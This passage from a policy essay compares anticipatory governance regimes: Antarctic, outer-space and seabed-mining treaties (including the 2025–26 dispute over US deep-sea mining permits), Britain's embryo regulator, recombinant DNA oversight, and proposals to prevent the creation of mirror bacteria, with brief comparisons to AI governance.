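- Green candidates won five seats in the Tasmanian state election nine days before Hawke's announcement.
- Britain passed a law in July 1989 so that it could ratify the convention, and the United States also went on supporting it for some time. Both governments knew about the same spills.

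The two spills were unrelated to mining in Antarctica, but they most likely strengthened a campaign that already had a proposal, much as the elixir deaths strengthened the American drug bill. Domestic politics probably decided which governments took up the proposal. Under the ratification rule, Australia's refusal alone was enough to stop the convention from taking effect.

The consultative parties signed the Madrid Protocol on October 4, 1991, and it took effect in January 1998. It bans all mineral activity except scientific research. From 2048, a country can ask for a conference to review the ban, and many people mistake that date for the ban's expiry. To lift the ban after such a conference, all 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991 would have to ratify the change, and binding rules on mining would have to be in force first. The United States held out in 1991 until negotiators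 added a withdrawal clause. It lets any member leave, at two years' notice, if governments adopt a change that does not take effect within three years.

The protocol also set up an advisory Committee for Environmental Protection. Each country enforces the ban through its own laws. Nobody had found a deposit in Antarctica worth mining, so governments gave up very little by agreeing to the ban.

### Outer space

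In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The radiation damaged several satellites, including Britain's first. The following year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in space, and both superpowers supported a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 made the resolution's ban on these weapons legally binding.

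The treaty also bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other part of space as territory, and from building military bases on the Moon. Governments are responsible for whatever their companies do in space, so each has to authorise and supervise its own operators. Each government decides how strictly to do this, for example in its rules on commercial spaceflight.

The Outer Space Treaty has large gaps. Ballistic missiles travel through space without entering orbit, so the treaty does not cover them. It also does not forbid conventional weapons in orbit or attacks on satellites from the ground. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a system that would put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed one circuit. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said this did not break the treaty.

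No agency supervises compliance with the Outer Space Treaty. A United Nations committee discusses space law and decides by consensus, and a small UN office keeps a register of the objects that countries launch. The treaty lets members visit one another's stations on the Moon if they give notice, but gives them no right to inspect satellites. A government that suspects a satellite carries a nuclear weapon therefore has to rely on intelligence agencies and diplomacy.

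As far as anyone knows, no country has ever put a nuclear weapon in orbit. One reason is that a warhead in orbit costs more than one on a missile, is harder to maintain, and passes over its target only at certain times. Under the treaty, each superpower therefore gave up something it did not much want, provided that the other gave it up too.

Countries may now have a reason to put nuclear weapons in orbit. In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. Unlike a bomb aimed at a city, such a weapon would be useful in orbit. That April, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Only the Council could order a country to comply with the ban, and Russia can veto any such order.

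### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of December 1979 tried to settle who would profit from space. It declared the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". Members promised that when mining was "about to become feasible", they would set up an international system to govern it and share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries.

The American delegation had accepted the text of the Moon Agreement in the UN committee, but the United States never signed it. The L5 Society, a group that wanted people to live in space, lobbied the Senate against it, arguing that no company would invest in mining if an unknown future body could decide what happened to the profits. The Soviet Union and China also stayed out. India and France signed but did not ratify. Only 18 countries ever joined, none of which could send people into space on its own rockets, and Saudi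 Arabia left in 2024.

Congress passed a law in 2015 that lets American companies own whatever they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar ones. More than 50 countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that treat mining as compatible with the ban on claiming territory. Countries are therefore writing the rules that the Moon Agreement left for later into their own national laws, and most of these countries hope to mine or to host mining companies.

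### The deep seabed

Polymetallic nodules are potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Sailors on the British ship *Challenger* found the first ones in 1873. In the 1960s a well-known book predicted that mining them would be enormously profitable. In November 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, warned that the countries with the best technology would seize the ocean floor and put weapons on it. He proposed that governments treat the ocean floor as the common heritage of mankind.

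Negotiations on a Law of the Sea Convention began in 1973 and took nine years. The Convention gave the new International Seabed Authority control of all mining on the seabed beyond national waters, which lawyers call "the Area". No country can claim any part of it, and countries must share the financial benefits fairly. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private companies would have to sell the Enterprise their technology, and the Convention limited how much metal they could produce, to protect countries with mines on land.

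President Reagan rejected these terms, and the United States voted against the Convention in 1982. Other industrial countries refused to sign, or signed but did not ratify. Congress had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, which allowed the United States to license its own companies until it joined a treaty it found acceptable.

Metal prices then fell, and it became clear that nobody would mine the seabed for decades. In 1994 governments rewrote the rules just before the Convention took effect. They dropped the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the obligation on governments to finance the Enterprise's first mine. They also gave groups of large consumers, investors and producers enough votes on the Authority's governing Council to block decisions. Germany, Japan, Britain and others then joined. The United States signed the new agreement,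 but the Senate never approved it.

The Authority now has more than 170 members, but the United States is not one of them. In July 2026 Italy won a seat on the Council on the understanding that it would give the seat up if the United States joined, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

The Authority has by far the strongest formal powers of any body in these regimes. Nobody from a member country may explore or mine the Area without a contract from it. It can inspect contractors, fine them, and suspend or cancel their rights, and a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea hears disputes. But the 1994 changes made it hard for the Council to refuse an application that the Authority's technical commission has recommended. Such an application succeeds unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in each of its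 voting groups, vote against it.

### An unfinished mining code

The Authority adopted rules for exploring the seabed in 2000, 2010 and 2012, one set for each type of mineral. It has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The rules for actual mining, known as the mining code, are still a draft. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) describes the Enterprise as still "in development", more than 30 years after the Authority opened.

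In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru tried to speed up work on the code by invoking a clause in the 1994 agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish it. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The Authority missed the deadline in July 2023. A company can apply to mine without a finished code, but none has yet done so.

The delay comes partly from disagreement about whether to mine at all. Forty-six countries now want a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about life on the deep seabed, while others complain that the rules are late. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that members still disagree on how to share the profits and on whether the code covers all minerals or only nodules. Collingridge would have recognised another difficulty.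 Some delegates want mining companies to pay for the environmental damage they cause, but nobody knows how to price damage to ecosystems that scientists have barely studied.

A regulator that waits for better evidence may also delay that evidence, because contractors do much of the environmental research in their areas. The head of the technical commission told the Council in July that many contractors were spending far less on exploration than they had planned, and that they blamed the missing code.

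### The American permits

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission to mine under the 1980 US law. On April 24, President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, in American waters and beyond. Because the United States never joined the Convention, the Authority has no power over its government. But the Authority has some power over The Metals Company, which holds exploration contracts from it through two subsidiaries, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining.

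| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Authority opens an inquiry into whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries are keeping to their contracts |
| January 2026 | It asks all 21 contractors to report possible breaches, and none reports any |
| July 18, 2026 | The tribunal lets the inquiry continue but tells the Authority to respect the subsidiaries' right to a fair process |
| July 2026 | The Council extends NORI's contract by five years and puts off the code until at least March 2027 |
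| August 2026 | The US ocean agency, NOAA, publishes The Metals Company's application |
| September 30, 2026 | Conservation groups sue NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company |
| December 4, 2026 | A second company announces that NOAA has found its exploration application fully compliant |

The contract extension is the most awkward of these events for the Authority. NORI met the formal criteria for renewal, so the Council gave it another five years of exclusive rights while its sister company was asking the United States for rights in the same places. According to the closing analysis by Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), a Greenpeace representative at the meeting accused the company of using data collected under the Authority's contracts to prepare its American application. The United States replied that every application met the relevant requirements and that none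 had yet been approved. ICAS's *Beyond the Mining Code* argues that the Authority's legitimacy now depends as much on fair procedures as on what it decides. That seems right, since a court could have overturned a hasty punishment.

The American claims have grown quickly. In *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), Alberts and Alegría of Mongabay map out the claims in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico that attracts most of the interest. They calculate that companies hold or have applied for American rights to an area about half as large as the one the Authority has designated for mining there. Most of the applications arrived within 18 months, whereas the Authority has been issuing licences for 25 years. Some of the claims overlap the Authority's contracts, some overlap areas it had reserved for developing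 countries, and some overlap each other.

NOAA had still not issued a mining permit for international waters by early December. The Metals Company expected a decision by the middle of the month (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). On November 19 the government auctioned two seabed leases near American Samoa, but these are in American waters, where the Authority has no role. Both leases went for the minimum bid of $3 million to the only bidder (Wieffering, *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa*, 2026). This suggests that investors are not yet sure seabed mining will be profitable.

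The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, thinks a finished code would draw companies back. Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency* quotes her as saying it would make the American route "a less attractive option". She may be right, because banks and customers prefer an undisputed legal title. But a strict code would also make the Authority's route more expensive, and the companies already applying to the United States are the ones most likely to be put off.

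### Why governments could agree early

The usual explanation for these treaties is that little money was yet at stake, few countries could act, nobody knew who would gain, and the main rivals feared each other. The failures help show how much each condition mattered.

The seabed is the best test of how expected profits affect agreement on a treaty, because expectations changed during the negotiations. While delegates thought nodules would be very valuable, they argued for nine years and still failed to win the support of the main industrial countries. Those countries joined, giving the regime its widest support, only after mining had come to look unprofitable. Low prices were not the only reason, since the Cold War had ended and many developing countries had become friendlier to private investment.

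Agreement was easier when few countries were able to operate in an area, especially if those countries wrote the treaty themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union largely settled the Outer Space Treaty between themselves, and all twelve countries with Antarctic research stations in the late 1950s negotiated the Antarctic Treaty. Around 150 countries took part in the seabed talks, and most had no means of mining. They had good reasons to want a share, but their large majority allowed them to write terms that the few countries likely to mine then refused.

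Uncertainty about who will profit is the weakest of the four explanations. In theory, people who do not know whether they will be rich or poor should agree on fair rules more easily. Nobody knew in 1979 who would profit from the Moon, yet the space powers rejected the Moon Agreement. They knew which countries were likely to get there first, and that the agreement would require those countries to share the benefits.

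Mutual fear seems to matter more. Each superpower cared more about keeping the other's nuclear weapons out of Antarctica and orbit than about putting its own there, so a ban left both better off. Fear of war does not help countries divide mining profits, because a larger share for one country means a smaller share for another.

This suggests a fifth condition, which is what the treaty requires of countries. The most successful agreements banned activities that countries had little immediate reason to pursue. The Moon Agreement and the original seabed rules, by contrast, were attempts to decide in advance how to divide wealth. Even in Antarctica, governments failed to bring detailed mining rules into force, but they did ban mining, so they did not have to agree on who would own the minerals.

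The Option Space, a newsletter that compares historical warning shots with possible AI ones, accepts that the Antarctic and space treaties came before any major disaster. It doubts that governments can repeat this with AI, because of commercial competition, political polarisation and the growing tendency to treat AI as a national security issue. The comparison is weaker still because AI companies already earn large revenues, whereas the nodule companies have yet to sell any metal from commercial mining. The closer parallel may be the ban on weapons in orbit, where two rivals gave up one unattractive use of a technology while competing hard in everything else.

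### When exploitation starts to pay

The regimes can be judged by the same four questions as any other early institution. They differ most in their power to compel compliance and in how they cope once exploitation begins.

| Regime | In place before serious harm? | Can it compel? | Do countries obey? | Has it coped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty and Madrid Protocol | Yes, for war and mining | Inspectors can only report, and each country enforces the rules itself | Yes, so far | Well with military rivalry, untested on mining |
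| Outer Space Treaty | Yes, for weapons in orbit | No agency | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Partly, since it leaves out most weapons |
| Moon Agreement | Yes | No, since members never set up the planned system | No space power of any size joined | No, national laws have overtaken it |
| Seabed regime | Yes | Yes over its contractors, but not over the United States | Mostly, but in dispute since 2025 | Not yet, with the code unfinished |

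Nearly all of the good compliance record in Antarctica and space comes from a period when breaking the rules would have earned nobody any money. One Antarctic business that does make money is fishing for krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. A separate commission of treaty members and other countries sets the catch limits, and it also decides by consensus. In 2024 its members could not agree to renew a rule that spread the catch over several areas to protect local wildlife. The overall limit stayed in force, and the fishery closed early the following year when the fleet reached that limit for the first time.

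Oil could eventually put the same pressure on the mining ban. In 2020 a Russian state company said its surveys pointed to very large amounts of oil and gas under Antarctic waters. Russia describes such surveys as science, which the Madrid Protocol allows, and a seismic survey done for science looks much like one done to find oil. Extracting oil there would still cost far more than elsewhere, and for now that cost probably deters drilling at least as well as the law does.

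The seabed is the first of these places where a profitable industry might be close, and so far nobody has tried to abolish the regime. Members still support the Authority's exclusive control. They discussed asking the tribunal's judges for an opinion on mining outside the regime, but in July they could not agree on the questions. Companies do not need to abolish an early institution if a powerful country outside it will offer them another licence. The Metals Company is keeping its contracts with the Authority while it applies for American permits.

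The Authority's members have one source of leverage that does not depend on the United States. The Convention forbids them to recognise rights to minerals taken from the Area outside its rules. Nodules are worthless until smelted, and The Metals Company has planned to process its first ones in Japan, a member of the Authority. If NOAA grants the permit, the Japanese government may have to decide whether to let the cargo in.

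## Regulators built ahead of reproductive and genetic technologies

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has licensed fertility clinics and embryo research since 1991, backed by criminal law. It is probably the best example of an early regulator that had binding powers from the start and used them, whereas the International Seabed Authority has strong legal powers but has yet to license a mine. Other countries regulated reproductive and genetic technologies differently. The United States controlled genetic engineering mainly through research grants, Australia gave a gene technology regulator full legal powers, and Canada created a fertility agency that never licensed a clinic.

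### From the first IVF baby to the 1990 Act

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham, England, in July 1978. In IVF, sperm fertilises an egg in a laboratory dish, and a doctor places the embryo in the womb. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes the technique as largely unregulated in Britain at the time. The Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public research money, had refused in 1971 to fund the technique's inventors, partly because nobody could show that the children would be healthy.

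In 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its terms of reference covered "recent and potential developments". *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families* stresses this phrase because it asked the committee to consider techniques that did not yet exist. The committee took evidence from around 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that the committee never published this evidence or explained how it had used it.

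The Warnock committee reported in July 1984. It recommended a statutory body to license infertility treatment and embryo research, and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Seven of the 16 members dissented from some of the advice on research, and three of them opposed all embryo research.

Parliament was more hostile to embryo research than the committee. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) reports that most of the peers and MPs who spoke that autumn opposed it, often using arguments from the abortion debate. Within days of the Lords debate, MRC officials were discussing a voluntary licensing scheme. According to one of their memos, the health secretary was worried about pressure for a moratorium and was also thinking of suggesting self-regulation.

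The Medical Research Council (MRC) and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority in early 1985. A minister told MPs in April that the MRC would pay for it from its existing grant and that the cost was "likely to be modest" (Hansard (1985)). The authority could approve clinics and research projects, but it had no legal power over anyone who ignored it.

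By then a ban was a real possibility. In December 1984 the MP Enoch Powell had introduced a bill to prohibit creating or using human embryos for any purpose except helping an infertile woman become pregnant. The Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985. It failed only because its opponents used up the parliamentary time it needed.

Three Cambridge researchers, Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt, had already begun lobbying MPs. Their strongest argument was preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), testing an embryo for an inherited disease before placing it in the womb. A poll in April 1985 found that support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. PGD also divided opponents of embryo research, as Powell approved of it and lost allies who objected to discarding any embryo.

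PGD did not yet work in humans, and Powell's supporters demanded to see the research projects that a ban would stop. Work on PGD increased sharply from 1986. In April 1990, five days before the decisive vote in the Commons, a London team announced the first pregnancy after PGD. MPs then voted 364 to 193 for a version of the main clause that licensed embryo research, over one that banned it.

Theodosiou and Johnson conclude that the political threat helped to bring about the medical advance. Johnson was one of the three original campaigners, so this is partly a participant's account, though it draws heavily on archives and parliamentary records. It also shows that researchers, unusually, wanted a regulator with real powers, because they expected a ban without one. *The embryo as moral work object* calls the creation of the HFEA crucial to passing the 1990 Act because it made research publicly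 accountable.

### Licences, inspections and 14 days

The HFEA began licensing on August 1, 1991, 13 years after the first IVF birth. The 1990 Act makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The system works roughly like this:

- Each clinic or laboratory names a "person responsible", who must make sure that everyone there follows the Act and the licence conditions.
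- Inspectors visit before the HFEA grants a licence and at least every two years afterwards.
- Each research project needs its own licence, for up to three years. The HFEA must be satisfied that the project serves a purpose listed in the law and cannot be done without human embryos.
- Clinics report their treatments to a central register, which *Why uterine transplantation requires us to rethink the role of the pre-conception* dates back to the HFEA's first day of licensing.
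- The HFEA can add conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

Working without a licence can bring two years in prison, and doing something no licence can permit, such as keeping an embryo past the 14-day limit, can bring ten. The chair and more than half of the other HFEA members must come from outside medicine and embryo research, which makes it harder for the people the HFEA regulates to dominate it.

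The 14-day limit is based on roughly when the primitive streak appears. This line of cells marks where the body will form, and after it appears the embryo can no longer split into twins. The law forbids keeping an embryo once the streak has appeared or 14 days have passed, whichever comes first, not counting time in a freezer. Other stages could have served as the boundary, but Warnock wanted a number because anyone could count the days. In an interview described in Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*, she named the limit and the HFEA as the committee's two best achievements.

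For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, since they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. In 2024 the HFEA recommended raising it to 28 days, a change that requires a decision by Parliament. A fixed limit in a statute is easy to enforce and reassures the public, but it is hard to adjust when the science changes.

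The HFEA also made ordinary regulatory mistakes. In 2002 it emerged that a clinic in Leeds had fertilised a woman's eggs with the wrong man's sperm, and an official inquiry later criticised the HFEA's inspections as well as the clinic. Governments have planned more than once to merge or abolish the HFEA, but none has done so. Cave (2023) considers the Warnock report a model for other countries and other ethically charged sciences.

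### Cloning and mitochondrial donation

The 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. An anti-abortion group argued that the Act therefore did not cover cloned human embryos, and in November 2001 the High Court agreed. Less than three weeks later, Parliament banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. Higher courts then decided that the Act had covered cloning all along. Having a regulator already in place did not remove the need for a new law, but it meant that Parliament and the courts had an existing system they could fix quickly.

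Mitochondrial donation was a better test, because officials had years to prepare. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal diseases. In Britain, embryologists fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, remove the nuclear DNA from both, and put the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor's egg. The child gets nearly all its DNA from its parents and healthy mitochondria from the donor.

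According to *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation*, researchers first developed mitochondrial donation in mice, decades before anyone used it on patients. Mouse and human embryos differed too much for the mouse results to show whether it would work in people, so a team in Newcastle needed human embryos, which it could legally study under an HFEA licence.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
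| 2008 | Parliament bans genetically altered embryos in treatment, but lets ministers propose an exception for mitochondrial disease |
| 2011–2014 | Experts convened by the HFEA review the science three times, and the HFEA consults the public |
| February 2015 | The Commons approves the exception by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48 |
| October 2015 | The rules take effect |
| December 2016 | After a fourth review, the HFEA decides to allow cautious use |
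| March 2017 | The Newcastle clinic gets its licence |
| July 2025 | The Newcastle team reports eight births |

Even a clinic licensed for mitochondrial donation needs the HFEA's approval for each patient. The eight babies reported in 2025 were healthy at birth. Six had 95–100% less of the faulty mitochondrial DNA than they would otherwise have inherited, and the other two had 77–88% less. Nobody yet knows whether the faulty DNA will increase as the children grow, so doctors are monitoring them.

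This was slow, and some women will have become too old for treatment while they waited. But in the United States, which has no comparable system, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since December 2015 from considering applications to create genetically altered embryos for pregnancy. In 2016 a New York doctor who had carried out a version of the procedure partly in Mexico announced the birth of a boy. In this case the stricter regulator made a controversial treatment easier to obtain legally, because Parliament trusted it to refuse unsuitable cases.

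### Recombinant DNA and the power of grants

In the early 1970s scientists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off.

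In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or would put DNA from animal viruses into them. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, which it did that October. Almost all researchers seem to have obeyed the moratorium, though it had no legal force. Few laboratories could yet do the work, and most of the scientists in them knew each other.

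About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments would remain prohibited. The meeting concentrated on accidents and mostly left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

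The NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Universities had to set up local safety committees, and the NIH could withdraw grants from those that broke the rules. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants for trying an unapproved gene therapy on two patients in 1980, even though he did it abroad, in Israel and Italy.

Companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines, although most promised to follow them. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory there, including private ones. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the rules to everyone, but none passed. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and new experiments suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. An advantage of attaching rules to funding is that the agency can change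 them without Congress, and the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978.

The weakness of relying on grants became clearer after research moved into medicine. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial in Philadelphia. The NIH then asked researchers using the same type of virus for their records. They sent 691 reports of serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had previously submitted. Most of these events probably had causes other than the therapy, but a regulator cannot judge that without the reports.

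Britain regulated the same technology through existing law. A government working party reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and a Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group started reviewing experiments in 1976. Its members included trade unionists and members of the public as well as scientists. The group could only advise, but from August 1978 regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act required every laboratory, including commercial ones, to notify the group and the safety inspectorate before starting such experiments. A 1973 smallpox leak from a London laboratory, which killed two people, may have made officials more willing to treat research as a workplace hazard.

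### Australia's regulator and Canada's agency

Australia relied on voluntary oversight of genetic engineering for 25 years. By the late 1990s companies wanted to sell genetically modified crops, and much of the public distrusted them. In 2000 the company Aventis was found to have breached the guidelines for trials of modified canola in South Australia, and the government's advisory committee could not prosecute it.

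Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 created a Gene Technology Regulator, who started work in June 2001. The Act bans any work with a genetically modified organism unless it is licensed or falls into a permitted category. Serious breaches can bring up to five years in prison. Nobody in government can tell the Regulator how to decide a particular application. The Regulator considers only risks to health and the environment, so several states were able to block modified canola for commercial reasons after the Regulator approved it in 2003.

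The Australian system has adapted with little upheaval. The Act required an independent review after about four years, and governments have held further reviews since. In 2019 Australia stopped treating organisms as genetically modified if scientists had used only the simplest forms of gene editing, which add no new DNA. The Australian arrangement resembles one that would suit a regulator created before a disaster, with compulsory review but no expiry date.

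Canada also started early, appointing a royal commission on reproductive technology in 1989. The commission recommended a national licensing body in 1993. A first bill died when an election was called in 1997. Parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in March 2004, and Assisted Human Reproduction Canada opened in 2006.

The 2004 Act banned some practices outright, including human cloning and paying surrogate mothers, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. It also required licences for other activities, but these provisions could not take effect until the health department had written detailed rules. The department produced only one set, on consent, and those rules did not allow the agency to license anybody.

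Quebec had meanwhile gone to court, arguing that medicine was a matter for the provinces. In December 2010 a closely divided Supreme Court of Canada struck down most of the licensing provisions. Quebec had not challenged the main bans, which survived. The government announced the agency's closure in 2012 and passed its few remaining duties to the health department.

The agency had existed for almost five years without issuing a licence before the court ruling that is usually blamed for its failure. Uncertainty about the case was one reason for the delay. Canada could have avoided much of the problem by negotiating with the provinces first, as Australia did with its states, which agreed to pass matching laws.

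### How some of these bodies came to have binding powers

| Body | Started | Power over the people it regulated | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Licensing Authority, Britain | 1985 | Approval only | Researchers set it up to head off a ban |
| HFEA, Britain | 1991 | Licences, backed by criminal law | MPs were choosing between licensing and a ban |
| NIH committee, US | 1974 | Conditions on grants | Fears faded before Congress passed a law |
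| Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, Britain | 1976 | Advice, with compulsory notification from 1978 | Workplace safety law already covered laboratories |
| Gene Technology Regulator, Australia | 2001 | Licences, backed by criminal law | Companies needed public trust, and the states agreed |
| Assisted Human Reproduction Canada | 2006 | Licensing powers that never took effect | No rules, then a constitutional defeat |

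These differences seem to reflect what the regulated people expected to happen without a law. British embryo researchers faced a ban, and Australian companies faced customers and state governments that might reject their crops. American biologists already had workable guidelines, so a law offered them little except more restrictions. The strength of the scientific evidence does not explain the differences, because scientists had more specific fears about recombinant DNA in 1975 than about IVF in 1990, yet the American committee had weaker powers than the HFEA.

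The British argument over embryos lasted because it concerned a moral question that no experiment could settle. The American argument was about whether modified bacteria would make people ill, and new evidence calmed it within about three years. This suggests that support for passing a binding law before a disaster may disappear if the early evidence is reassuring, even though that evidence covers only the experiments people have tried so far.

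### Whether they were early, and whether the danger was real

The HFEA was clearly late for IVF itself, since clinics had treated thousands of patients by 1991. The technique was still rare when the Warnock inquiry began, though. *The beginning of becoming a human* reports that Louise Brown's sister, born four years after her, was said to be the world's fortieth IVF child. The HFEA was early for other things it controls, such as growing embryos to 14 days and replacing mitochondria, so it counts as anticipatory for much of embryo research.

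The objection that the feared harms were small is harder to answer, because some of the harms that worried Parliament were not injuries. Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose* argues that the HFEA's main purpose is to maintain respect for the human embryo, and that protecting patients comes second. The trust grew out of the 1980s campaign for embryo research, but its reading fits the debates of the time. On this view, the HFEA is good evidence that moral alarm can produce a strong regulator, but weaker evidence that governments will act early against a physical danger.

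IVF did have one serious and measurable danger, multiple births. Twins and triplets are much more likely to be born early and to die or suffer lasting harm. The HFEA limited the number of embryos that doctors could transfer and later pressed clinics to transfer one at a time. Multiple births fell from about 28% of IVF births in the 1990s to 6% in 2019. Rates also fell in countries with other systems, so the fall was not all due to the HFEA. But in 2009 a 33-year-old Californian gave birth to octuplets after a doctor transferred 12 embryos. The British limit for a patient her age was two. American professional guidelines also advised against transferring so many, but the doctor lost his medical licence only afterwards.

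The objection is stronger for recombinant DNA. No known epidemic has come from a modified organism escaping a laboratory, and the tests of the late 1970s suggest that most of the original experiments were never very dangerous. The precautions delayed some useful research for a few years. That delay was worth accepting to find out how dangerous the experiments were, and it was short mainly because the NIH could loosen its rules as the evidence came in.

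### Mirror bacteria

It may not be possible to learn by experience in this way with mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms. Living things nearly always use left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, dates the first scientific warning to 1992 and reports estimates that the technology is 10 to 30 years away. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, give the same range.

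Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Most antibiotics would not work on them. Doctors might be able to develop new treatments for people, but protecting every vulnerable species would probably be impossible. Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria could find enough food, because the molecules around them would have the wrong handedness, although some nutrients have no handedness.

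In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. The appeal resembles Berg's letter of 1974, but Berg's group wanted a pause before useful research resumed, while the 2024 group wants mirror organisms never to exist. The 2024 request should be easier to accept because the benefits of mirror organisms look small. Their main proposed use is to manufacture mirror molecules for medicines, which chemists can already make without a living cell.

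*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that adaptive rules would offer little protection, since there may be few warning signs and containment could fail with the first successful experiment. Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible choices still applies, but here it favours not starting. The paper recommends that the United States begin work on legislation and treaties now, promise never to make mirror life, and cooperate closely with China.

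The proposals agree on the aim but differ on where to draw the line:

- Carnegie Endowment (2025), from a Washington think tank, suggests an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders first, with regulation of key technologies after more discussion.
- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for a global forum to define red lines.
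- Some scientists would ban mirror ribosomes, the structures that would build a mirror cell's proteins, because they are a crucial step towards a whole organism.
- At a Geneva meeting described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), one adviser preferred a few narrow prohibitions to a sweeping framework that tries to anticipate every danger.

A ban on ribosomes would stop the work earlier and be easier to check than a ban on finished organisms, but it would also block some research with other uses.

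Governments have so far done little about mirror biology beyond acknowledging the risk. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) lists it among the longer-term risks that AI, gene synthesis and automated laboratories could make possible. According to an entry by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which campaigns on the subject, the strategy also commits Britain to work on reducing the risk (GCBR Organization Updates (2026)). In February 2026 an American nonprofit and a Chinese arms control association agreed that mirror organisms "should never be created" (NTI (2026)), but neither can bind its government.

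The question of who funds the warnings also came up at the GESDA meeting. Much of the recent money has come from philanthropies concerned with existential risk, which may make some governments suspicious. This is a good reason to have scientists without that funding check the risk assessment, although the source of the money does not make the biology wrong.

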